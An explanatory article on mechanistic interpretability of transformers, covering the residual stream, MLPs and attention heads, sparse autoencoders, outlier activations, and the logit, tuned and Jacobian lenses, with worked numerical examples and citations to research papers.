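# Interpreting the Residual Stream, MLPs and Attention: Which Tools Fit Which Part of a Transformer

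## How the residual stream, MLPs and attention fit together

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary) that could come next. Almost all of these models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, or parameters, which are the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody writes down what those numbers are for. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out by studying the weights and the activations, the intermediate values that the network produces while it processes a text. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, partly because tests of a model's outputs can confirm that it has a capability but not that it lacks one (Barez,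 Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

Interpretability researchers usually divide a transformer into three kinds of parts. The residual stream is a running vector that the model keeps at each token position. Feed-forward layers, usually called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), compute within a single position, and attention heads move information between positions. This picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic. They rearranged the standard equations into a form that can be split into separate pieces. It gives the same outputs but would be very slow to run. They acknowledge that much of the algebra was already known, and their contribution was to use it for reverse engineering.

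### One token, from embedding to prediction

GPT-2 small is a tiny model from 2019, but it makes a convenient example. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), which retrains it from scratch, describes it as having a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 768 numbers, and 12 blocks in sequence, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP.

Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet", with one token per word. The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix $W_E$, which holds a vector of 768 numbers for every vocabulary entry, and adds a vector that encodes the token's position. That gives five vectors, one per position. The vector at "cabinet" initially contains no information about "keys".

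Each block then changes the five vectors in two steps. Its attention heads compute an update for every position and add it to the vector there. Its MLP computes a second update from the result and adds that too. After twelve blocks, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields 50,257 scores called logits. A softmax turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A good model should prefer "are" to "is" here, which requires some attention head to have carried the information that the subject is plural from "keys" to "cabinet".

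Since every component only ever adds to the stream, the final vector at position $i$ is a plain sum:

$$x_i^{\text{final}} = x_i^{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{heads } h} h(x)_i + \sum_{\text{MLPs } m} m(x)_i$$

In GPT-2 small, the sum has 157 terms, ignoring constant offsets: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all components communicate through it. Researchers say a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the current vector by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds its output. What a component writes stays in the sum for all later components unless one of them cancels it by writing its negative.

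Later methods rely on the residual stream being a sum. Multiplication by $W_U$ distributes over that sum, so the logit for "are" is the sum of 157 contributions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this decomposition in full, but it treats vectors as rows, so its matrices appear in the reverse order from those here. Each contribution measures only a component's direct effect on the logit. A head in the second block may matter far more through how later components use its output.

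The other consequence is that when a head writes through a matrix $W_O$ and a later MLP reads through a matrix $W_{in}$, the product $W_{in}W_O$ describes how strongly the MLP responds to what the head wrote, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights.

### The MLP

An MLP takes the vector $x$ at one position and computes

$$m(x) = W_{out}\, f(W_{in}\, x)$$

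where $f$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; GPT-2 uses a smoother relative, GELU. (Many models also add constant bias vectors, which do not affect the argument.) The matrix $W_{in}$ takes the 768 numbers up to a larger set, typically four times as many, and $W_{out}$ brings them back down.

After $f$, each of those 3,072 intermediate values is the activation of one neuron. A neuron has a read vector, its row of $W_{in}$, and a write vector, its column of $W_{out}$. Its activation is $f$ applied to the dot product of the read vector with $x$. The neuron adds its write vector, scaled by this activation, to the stream, and the MLP's output is the sum of these scaled write vectors over all neurons.

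The MLP's formula uses only the vector at its own position. The MLP at "cabinet" can use the fact that the subject is plural only if an attention head has already put that fact into the vector at "cabinet". The model applies the same MLP weights at every position. In a standard transformer, the MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters.

Most recent models use a gated variant, in which a second matrix produces a multiplier for each neuron:

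$$m(x) = W_{out}\,\big(g(W_{gate}\,x) \odot W_{up}\,x\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and in the common version, SwiGLU, $g$ is a smooth function called SiLU or Swish. A gated neuron has two read vectors and one write vector. The gating still acts on each neuron separately before the output matrix combines them. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to split an MLP into independent groups.

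Many large models replace the single MLP with a mixture of experts, a collection of smaller MLPs from which a routing layer selects a few for each token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models do this. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that each mixture-of-experts layer has 128 experts in the larger model and 32 in the smaller, all with SwiGLU gates.

### The attention head

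An attention head performs two separable computations. One determines how much weight each position gives to each earlier one, and the other determines what information moves from the earlier position to the later one.

For the weights, the head multiplies the vector at the receiving position $i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vector at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The score for the pair is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d_{head}$. A softmax over positions turns the scores into attention weights:

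$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}\right)$$

For the content, the head multiplies each $x_j$ by a third matrix, $W_V$, takes the weighted sum over positions, and multiplies the result by a fourth, $W_O$:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The four matrices act only in pairs. The product $W_Q^T W_K$ is the head's QK circuit, which sets how strongly one position attends to another. The product $W_O W_V$ is its OV circuit, which sets what the head copies from a position it attends to. Elhage and colleagues first used these names for longer products that also include the embedding and unembedding matrices, and so relate tokens to tokens. Ferrando and colleagues use them for the short products.

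In the example, a head might have a QK circuit that gives a high score when the receiving position holds a noun and the earlier one holds the subject of the sentence. At "cabinet", most of the head's attention would then fall on "keys". Its OV circuit might pick out the part of the vector at "keys" that encodes plural number and write it, in some form, at "cabinet". Either circuit could change without the other. With the attention weights fixed at their values on a given text, the head's output is a linear function of the stream, because the head's only nonlinearity is in how it computes those weights.

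In GPT-2 small, queries, keys and values have 64 entries each, compared with the stream's 768, so both circuits are 768-by-768 matrices of rank 64 at most. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) point out in *Formulation* that a head can therefore read from and write to only low-dimensional subspaces of the stream, which are the same whatever the text.

Textbooks usually describe attention as stacking the results of all heads in a layer and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head gives exactly the sum above, so we can treat the heads as independent.

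Many current models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the score also reflects the distance between two tokens. In gpt-oss, each layer has 64 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so eight heads share each $W_K$ and $W_V$. The gpt-oss models also add a learned term to the softmax denominator, which lets a head's weights sum to less than one and the head attend to almost nothing.

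### Where the sum is not exact

The equations so far omit normalisation. The model normalises a copy of the stream before each attention layer and each MLP, and again before the unembedding, as the equations for the Qwen-2.5 models in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) show. The older method, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Its common replacement, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

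Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the learned scales in layer normalization are linear operations, so one can fold both into the weights of the next layer. The division is not linear, because the divisor depends on the whole vector. Suppose one component writes (3, 0) to a two-dimensional stream and another writes (0, 4). The root mean square of the total is about 3.54, so the next layer receives the first component's 3 as roughly 0.85. Without the second component, the divisor falls to about 2.12, and the next layer receives the same 3 as roughly 1.41.

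On any one text, the normalisation divisor is a single known number, and the contributions still add up after dividing each by it. Elhage and colleagues treat normalisation this way, as a variable reweighting of the terms. Comparisons across texts, across layers, or before and after an ablation (removing a component to see what changes) are harder because the divisor differs each time.

Some recent models also change the stream itself. DeepSeek (2026) built its V4 models with several parallel residual streams. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of them and writes its output back to all of them with different weights, while a further matrix mixes the streams with one another between layers:

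$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

Here the rows of $X_l$ are the parallel streams, $F_l$ is an attention layer or an MLP, and the model computes the mixing weights $A_l$, $B_l$ and $C_l$ from each input. The state is no longer a plain sum of everything the layers wrote, but it is still a weighted sum, because the mixing weights are fixed for a given input. The mixing acts only between streams, so it does not change the direction of any written vector. Li and colleagues report that several recent models use a simpler version in which $B_l$ is the identity, so the streams do not mix between layers.

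Kimi K3 departs from the sum in another way. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that the model groups its 93 layers into eight blocks, and that each layer's input is a learned mixture of at most nine vectors: the embedding, summaries of the finished blocks and the running total of the current block.

### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

The equations describe how vectors move and combine, but not what they mean. To describe meaning, interpretability researchers use the notion of a feature, a property of the input that the model represents. Examples could be "the subject is plural", "this text is French" or "this line is inside a code comment". Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing the feature inside the model should change behaviour related to the property.

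Most methods assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, $x \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and the dot product of $x$ with $\phi_i$ roughly measures that strength. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds only in some settings, because models seem to encode certain properties along curved surfaces or in other shapes.

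In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes an attention head's OV circuit as a map from features at one position to features at another. For example, a head that attends to the preceding token could turn the feature "this token is X" into "the previous token was X".

A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs many more features than that. The superposition hypothesis says that models fit in the extra features by letting their directions overlap. For example, three feature directions of length one can lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, its dot product with its own direction is 1 and its dot product with each of the others is −0.5, which a ReLU would set to zero. Two numbers are therefore enough to read any of the three features when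 it is present alone. If two are present at once, each at strength 1, both read as 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition is therefore accurate only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at any one time.

The plane also shows why single coordinates can mislead, since each of its two coordinates changes with more than one feature. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several unrelated concepts and each of them affects the model's behaviour through it. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but finding them does not prove superposition, because they can also arise in a network that has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

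### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sparse sums of many overlapping directions, one can try to recover the directions by training a second, smaller network on the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this in two steps. Its encoder maps an activation vector $x$ to a much longer vector $z$, most of whose entries should be zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original from $z$:

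$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction it represents. The columns form the dictionary. An SAE on GPT-2 small's residual stream with an expansion factor of 8 has 6,144 latents for 768 dimensions.

Training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

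The first term penalises the reconstruction error, the part of $x$ that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The second is the sum of the sizes of the latents' activations, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. Researchers want to keep L0, the number of latents active at once, low, but a count does not change under small adjustments to the weights and so provides no useful gradient for training. They therefore penalise the sum of sizes instead. The network could lower this penalty without switching any latents off by shrinking all its activations and lengthening the dictionary columns to compensate. Designers prevent this by fixing every column at length one.

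The penalty also makes the values of latents that should be active too small. Two popular variants avoid this by changing the encoder. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the maximum L0 directly. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and passes any value above it through unchanged.

A latent is a unit of the trained dictionary, and it may not match a feature of the model. To check, researchers usually start by looking at the texts that activate it most. The same encoder-decoder architecture can also learn to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector, and the network is then called a transcoder.

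## Why the three parts need different methods

The three parts need different methods partly because the residual stream is a stored state, while MLPs and attention heads are functions. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on any vector that a transformer produces, including the residual stream and the outputs of MLPs and attention layers, but a list of the features in a function's output does not describe the function. Which tool fits a part also depends on whether the part works within one position or across several, where its nonlinearity lies, whether its coordinate axes have a special role, and how many dimensions it writes to.

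### A neuron and a head in numbers

Take a residual stream with three coordinates. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if the current token is "bank", and the second, $x_2$, is 1 if the text is about rivers. The third starts at zero, and one MLP neuron writes to it:

$$x_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$$

The neuron outputs 0.5 at (1,1) and 0 at (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), so it computes an AND, and its output means "river bank". A linear function could not do this, even with a constant added, because any such function that gives 0 at the other three inputs also gives 0 at (1,1).

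An SAE trained on the stream after this MLP would probably learn a latent for the third coordinate. Given the state (1, 1, 0.5), the latent's activation would correctly show that "river bank" is on with strength 0.5, but not the rule that turned it on. A researcher could guess the rule from the fact that the latent is active only when both of the others are, but other rules fit the same data. For example, the product $0.5\,x_1 x_2$ matches the neuron's output on all four inputs but differs at (2, 0), where the product is 0 and the neuron gives 0.5. Telling the rules apart requires the neuron's weights or a tool that relates the MLP's input to its output, such as a transcoder.

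Now take a head at position 2 that can attend to positions 1 and 2, with scores of 2 and 0. The softmax gives weights of $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$ and 0.12. If the OV circuit extracts the number 3 from position 1 and the number 1 from position 2, the head writes $0.88 \times 3 + 0.12 \times 1 \approx 2.76$. Suppose the content at position 1 changes from 3 to −3 along a direction that the key matrix maps to zero, so the scores stay the same. The head now writes about −2.52. The vector at position 2 is the same in both cases before the head acts, so no tool that takes only that vector as input can predict the output.

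The scores affect the head's output separately from the content. If the scores are swapped and the content stays the same, the head writes about 1.24. If another earlier token also had a score of 2, the weight on position 1 would fall from 0.88 to 0.47, even though nothing at positions 1 or 2 had changed.

An SAE trained on the attention output would register the 2.76 but not which weights and content produced it, because many combinations add up to 2.76. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. An SAE computes each latent from one vector, using a linear encoder and a ReLU, while a unit of attention depends on attention weights and on the vectors at earlier positions.

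### Nonlinearity, axes and rank

The residual stream has no nonlinearity of its own. An MLP applies a nonlinearity at each neuron, while an attention head applies one only in the softmax, so a head with fixed attention weights is linear. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a tool for GPT-2 small that relies on this linearity to trace a latent back through earlier attention layers, step by step. The tool cannot trace back through the MLPs because their activation function is nonlinear.

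Activation functions also determine which axes matter. A space has a privileged basis if something about the model gives its coordinate axes a special role. An MLP's neurons have one by design. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the same vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Rotating the neurons' coordinates therefore changes what the MLP computes. An engineer can reorder the neurons or, with ReLU, double a neuron's read vector and halve its write vector without changing the result, but cannot mix neurons together.

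The residual stream allows much more freedom in the choice of basis. For any rotation $R$, we can replace every state $x$ by $Rx$, every reading matrix $W_{in}$ by $W_{in}R^T$ and every writing matrix $W_{out}$ by $RW_{out}$. Each component still receives the same input, because $W_{in}R^TRx = W_{in}x$. This also holds with RMSNorm if its learned scales have been folded into the next layer, since rotation preserves length. By this argument, a single coordinate of the stream should be no more meaningful than a random direction.

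The choice of basis is even freer inside an attention head. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, notes that any invertible matrix $M$ can turn $W_Q$ into $M^{-T}W_Q$ and $W_K$ into $MW_K$ without changing the product $W_Q^TW_K$. Single entries of a query or key therefore mean little, but the product can be studied meaningfully. Models that rotate queries and keys by position are a partial exception, because the rotation singles out particular two-dimensional planes. Bento uses only the weights to compute how much a head's scores can vary with the distance between tokens. In four models, this number correlates at −0.55 to −0.74 with how strongly a head helps to continue repeated sequences.

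The last property is rank, the number of dimensions a component can write to. A neuron writes along one direction, and a head in GPT-2 small writes to at most 64 dimensions. A layer's twelve heads could together cover all 768 dimensions of the residual stream only if their subspaces did not overlap.

| Property | Residual stream | MLP | Attention head |
|---|---|---|---|
| State or function | Stored vector | Function of one vector | Function of several vectors |
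| Positions | One vector at each | Works within one | Moves information from earlier to later ones |
| Nonlinearity | None | Activation function at each neuron | Softmax over positions |
| Privileged basis by design | None | The neurons | None, except the planes that rotary position encoding singles out |
| Dimensions written in GPT-2 small | Holds 768 | 1 per neuron, up to 768 per layer | Up to 64 per head, up to 768 per layer |
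| What a tool has to recover | Which directions are present | The rule from input to output | Where the head attends and what it copies |

### Outlier dimensions in the residual stream

Trained models do not fully match the table's entry for the residual stream's basis. If features pointed in random directions, each would spread over all $d$ coordinates, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size in each. In practice, a few coordinates take extreme values. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those dimensions exceeded a threshold of 6 at some point in a test batch.

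Because that threshold is arbitrary, they also measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy a distribution's tails are. Randomly oriented features should give a kurtosis of 3, the value for a normal distribution. The model's activations had a far higher kurtosis, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

They then looked for the cause of the outliers. Replacing layer normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove them. Rotating a trained model's weights barely changed its loss, so the model does not need these particular axes to work. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, and its activations had heavy tails in the coordinates where the layers computed but not in the stream itself. The remaining candidate was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts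 the step size for each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this on a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With stochastic gradient descent plus momentum, which has no preferred axes, it stayed near 0, though training needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence for a model of that size, but it may not carry over to models trained with newer algorithms. One of these, Muon, rescales updates along the singular directions of a whole matrix, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains. The developers of Kimi K2 used a modified form of it. If Adam is the cause, models trained with Muon should have weaker preferred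 axes, although developers usually still train the embeddings with Adam.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared nine transformers and three Mamba models. They matched each residual stream coordinate in one model to the best-correlated coordinate in another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This small gap appeared in every pair, and in a separate test on the Pythia models it grew during training. The best rotation they could find did far better than the original axes. Single coordinates therefore carry slightly more information than random directions, but most of the shared structure is not aligned with the axes, which favours tools that search for directions.

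In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained SAEs on the residual streams of nine copies of a small model, Pythia-70m, that differed in their random starting point. An SAE trained on one copy did worse on another than predicting the average activation would, but after one rotation, fitted on a single batch of text, it explained 85 to 99% of the variance. McCann could not distinguish these rotations statistically from random ones. This is compatible with the result of de Varda and colleagues, since such a test could easily miss a preference as slight as the one they found.

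### Very large activations

A more extreme effect occurs at a few tokens, where some coordinates reach values in the thousands. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these spikes through several models. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second of 32 layers writes them, they persist in the stream, and the MLP in the second-to-last layer cancels them by writing the opposite values. The MLP that creates them is gated, so each neuron multiplies two values, each computed from the input with a different read vector. In the neurons responsible for the spikes, the two read vectors are almost parallel, so the product grows with the square of the input's component along that direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger for the spikes to a single coordinate of that MLP's input.

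The spikes depend mostly on position. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues probed, over 98% of vocabulary entries produced spikes when placed first in the text. Normalisation then divides the whole vector by a number set mostly by the spikes, which shrinks the other components. Afterwards, the vectors of different spike tokens are nearly identical, and many heads attend to these tokens by default.

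Models don't need these spikes. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, and the standard design reached a peak activation of 3,818. Adding a second normalisation at the output of each block cut the peak to 520 and slightly improved the model's predictions. This result can fit with the evidence about Adam, since normalisation may explain why the spikes grow so large, while Adam may explain why they line up with single coordinates.

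A model that has learned to use the spikes depends on them. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that holding the three largest coordinates at zero or at their median throughout the network raised the loss in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, though it tested this on only eight sequences. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling a few outlier dimensions, less than 0.0001% of the parameters, severely disrupts models of the BERT family.

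The spikes make dictionary training harder because an error of just 1% on an entry of 3,000 adds 900 to the squared error, which can be more than all the ordinary coordinates add together. Researchers often leave out vectors with spikes. De Varda and colleagues dropped the first token of every sentence for this reason, so their comparison excludes the stream's most extreme values.

### How many dimensions each site uses

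The rank limits in the table are maxima. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many dimensions the activations use in practice. They collected 10 million vectors at each site, excluded rare outliers, and computed the singular values $\sigma_k$, which give the spread of the data along each of its main directions. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of their shares:

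$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 9 and 1 give about 1.38. The effective rank of attention outputs was around 60% of the available dimensions, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the top 39% of the attention output's dimensions was enough to recover 99% of the loss caused by deleting it. The same recovery took 95% of the dimensions for the MLP output and 97% for the residual stream.

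The effective rank of the attention output was low across the models tested, but that of the residual stream was not always high. In Qwen3-4B, the residual stream had an effective rank of 990, compared with 1,122 for the attention output. The residual stream also had the lower rank in Qwen3-8B on computer code.

Wang and colleagues trace the collapse largely to $W_O$, the matrix that maps the heads' results into the stream. The output's spread along any direction equals the spread of the heads' combined results along the corresponding direction, multiplied by how much $W_O$ stretches or shrinks it. They found that $W_O$ compresses the results into fewer dimensions than the heads supply. Their intuitive explanation is that several heads write to overlapping subspaces. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads of 128 dimensions each, so the heads could fill all 4,096 dimensions of the stream only if their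 subspaces didn't overlap.

The low effective rank of attention outputs may help explain why SAEs trained on them have many dead latents, which Wang and colleagues define as latents that never activate over 10 million tokens. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents, 64 of them active at once, on three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Between 55 and 76% of the latents were dead on attention outputs, compared with 0.06 to 8% on the residual stream. A likely reason is that a randomly initialised latent points largely in directions in which the data barely varies, so it is rarely selected to be active and receives no training signal when it isn't. In published SAEs for the same model, the last two layers of MLP outputs also had low effective rank and many dead latents, which supports a link with rank. But rank cannot be the whole explanation, because with 32 active latents, 46% were dead on the residual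 stream at layer 15 and only 7% at layer 7, although the effective ranks were almost equal. Wang and colleagues leave open whether low rank causes dead latents.

Their remedy is to initialise every latent inside the subspace that the data uses. They take the top 768 singular directions, project the random decoder directions onto them, and copy the result into the encoder. At layer 15, with 50 active latents out of 32,768, this cut the number of dead latents from about 16,100 to 4. An older remedy, an extra loss term that revives dead latents, left 55. Reconstruction improved less, with the normalised error falling from 0.334 to 0.317, compared with 0.322 for the older method.

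With a million latents, the new initialisation cut the share of dead ones from 87% to below 1%, but only when combined with SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates a latent's weights only when the latent is active. The initialisation brought little benefit on the residual stream and failed when training began with many active latents and gradually reduced the number. In a blind rating, the resulting latents were about as interpretable as before, so the method's benefit is a larger number of usable latents.

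### The same SAE recipe at all three sites

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one recipe to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. They measured how much of the activations' variance each SAE explained and how much the model's loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original vector. The SAEs explained a substantial share of the variance at all three sites, apart from a weak result for the larger dictionary on one early attention layer. The loss generally rose most with the SAEs trained on attention outputs. Doubling the number of active latents from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained but generally made the rise in loss smaller, so explaining most of the variance does not guarantee that an SAE has kept the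 information later layers use.

They suggest this is because attention outputs are more closely tied to context, so errors there do more harm. They did not test this explanation, and dead latents could also be the cause. Enlarging the dictionary from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents made the attention results less stable, which suggests that the problem is not just a shortage of latents.

A test based on word meaning ranks the sites differently. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" meaning outer space in one and a gap in the other. When the meanings differed, they checked whether the most active latent at that word also differed. In GPT-2 small, SAEs on attention outputs separated the meanings more often than those on MLP outputs or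 the residual stream. This makes sense because attention brings in the context that settles the meaning, while the residual stream also carries the word's identity, which is the same in both sentences. However, this score on its own also rewards inconsistency, because an SAE that chose its latents at random would separate almost every pair.

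## Reading the residual stream in words: the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

Each row of the unembedding matrix $W_U$ is a direction in the residual stream for one vocabulary entry, although the stream's own axes have no built-in meanings. A lens applies this matrix to the stream at an earlier layer and ranks the vocabulary by score, so a researcher can read the vector as a list of words.

This is possible because later components only add to the stream. If $h_\ell$ is the stream at one position after layer $\ell$, then

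$$x^{\text{final}} = h_\ell + (\text{everything that later layers write})$$

Apart from normalisation, $W_U h_\ell$ is therefore one part of the final logits. The rest comes from what the later layers do with $h_\ell$, and lenses differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, ignores the later layers altogether:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

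This is exactly the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing. Using it to find out what $h_\ell$ represents also assumes that all layers share the same coordinates. Suppose a stream has two coordinates and the unembedding reads the word "spider" from the second. A middle layer stores the concept in the first coordinate, and a later layer copies it into the second. The middle state is (1, 0), so the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0, although the final state (1, 1) gives it a score of 1.

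The assumption is safer near the output, where few layers remain to change the representation. *J-Space* (2026), an online explainer, shows this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model with 34 layers. The prompt was a sentence about the animal that spins webs, cut off just before it stated a fact about that animal. In the lower layers shown, the logit lens ranked fillers such as "been" and "not" highly. "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

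### The tuned lens

A tuned lens puts a trained map for each layer in front of the unembedding:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ until the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. The map can undo a change of coordinates like the one in the two-coordinate example. But it can also learn to use any other information in $h_\ell$ that helps predict the output, whether or not the model uses that information to produce it.

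That makes the tuned lens good at predicting the model's output but poor at showing intermediate steps, according to Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude models, numbering the layers from 0 to 100 by depth. On a prompt with the answer "red" and the unspoken intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appeared further down the list, if at all.

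They found that $A_\ell$ is effectively the identity in the first third of the network. The tuned lens outperforms the logit lens there only because of $b_\ell$, which encodes which tokens are common and is the same for every text. The tuned lens's better score in these layers is therefore little evidence of what the activation contains.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates what later layers do by taking derivatives. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and this one records how much each coordinate of the final stream changes when each coordinate of $h_\ell$ changes slightly. They average it over source positions $t$, over the same and all later positions $t'$, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

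$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The Jacobian lens reduces to the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity. In the two-coordinate example, the Jacobian of the copying layer turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), which gives "spider" its score of 1. In practice, the Jacobian lens usually uses derivatives taken at the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

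The average is necessary because the derivative on a single prompt reflects both what a direction means and how the model is about to use it there. Suppose that raising the "spider" direction by one unit raises the logit of "eight" by 1 in texts with a question about legs, and the logit of "spider" by 1 in texts where the animal is named next. On a prompt about legs, the derivative would label the direction "eight". If 1 text in 100 has a question about legs and 20 in 100 name the animal, the averages are 0.01 for "eight" and 0.2 for "spider". The lens then labels the direction "spider", the word it generally makes the model more likely to output.

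$J_\ell$ is an averaged linear approximation, so it is not exact for any particular prompt. Averaging also relies on concepts having roughly the same direction across contexts. On the Gemma prompt, though, *J-Space* reports that "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens showed anything relevant.

| Lens | Map before the unembedding | Main assumption | Typical failure |
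|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | None | All layers share coordinates | Meaningless words in earlier layers |
| Tuned | Trained to match the final prediction | What predicts the output is what the stream contains | Skips intermediate steps |
| Jacobian | Average derivative of the final stream | Small changes have similar effects across contexts | Poor at predicting the next token |

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a known concept that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. They checked how high each lens ranked that concept at a chosen position. The J-lens did best on all six sets and the tuned lens came last, although the J-lens had only a modest lead over the logit lens on two sets, including the two-step factual questions. For predicting the model's next token, however, the tuned lens was best at every depth, and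 the J-lens was worse than the logit lens through most of the network. The choice of lens therefore depends on whether one wants to read the coming output or the steps before it.

### Swapping one word for another

Finding "spider" in a readout does not show that the model uses it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues edited the stream along the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, which they call J-lens vectors. For a swap, they put the vectors for "spider" and "ant" side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$ and compute the stream's coordinates along them, $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchange the two numbers and write the result back:

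$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

If the coordinates are 5 and 1, they become 1 and 5, and the part of the stream at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

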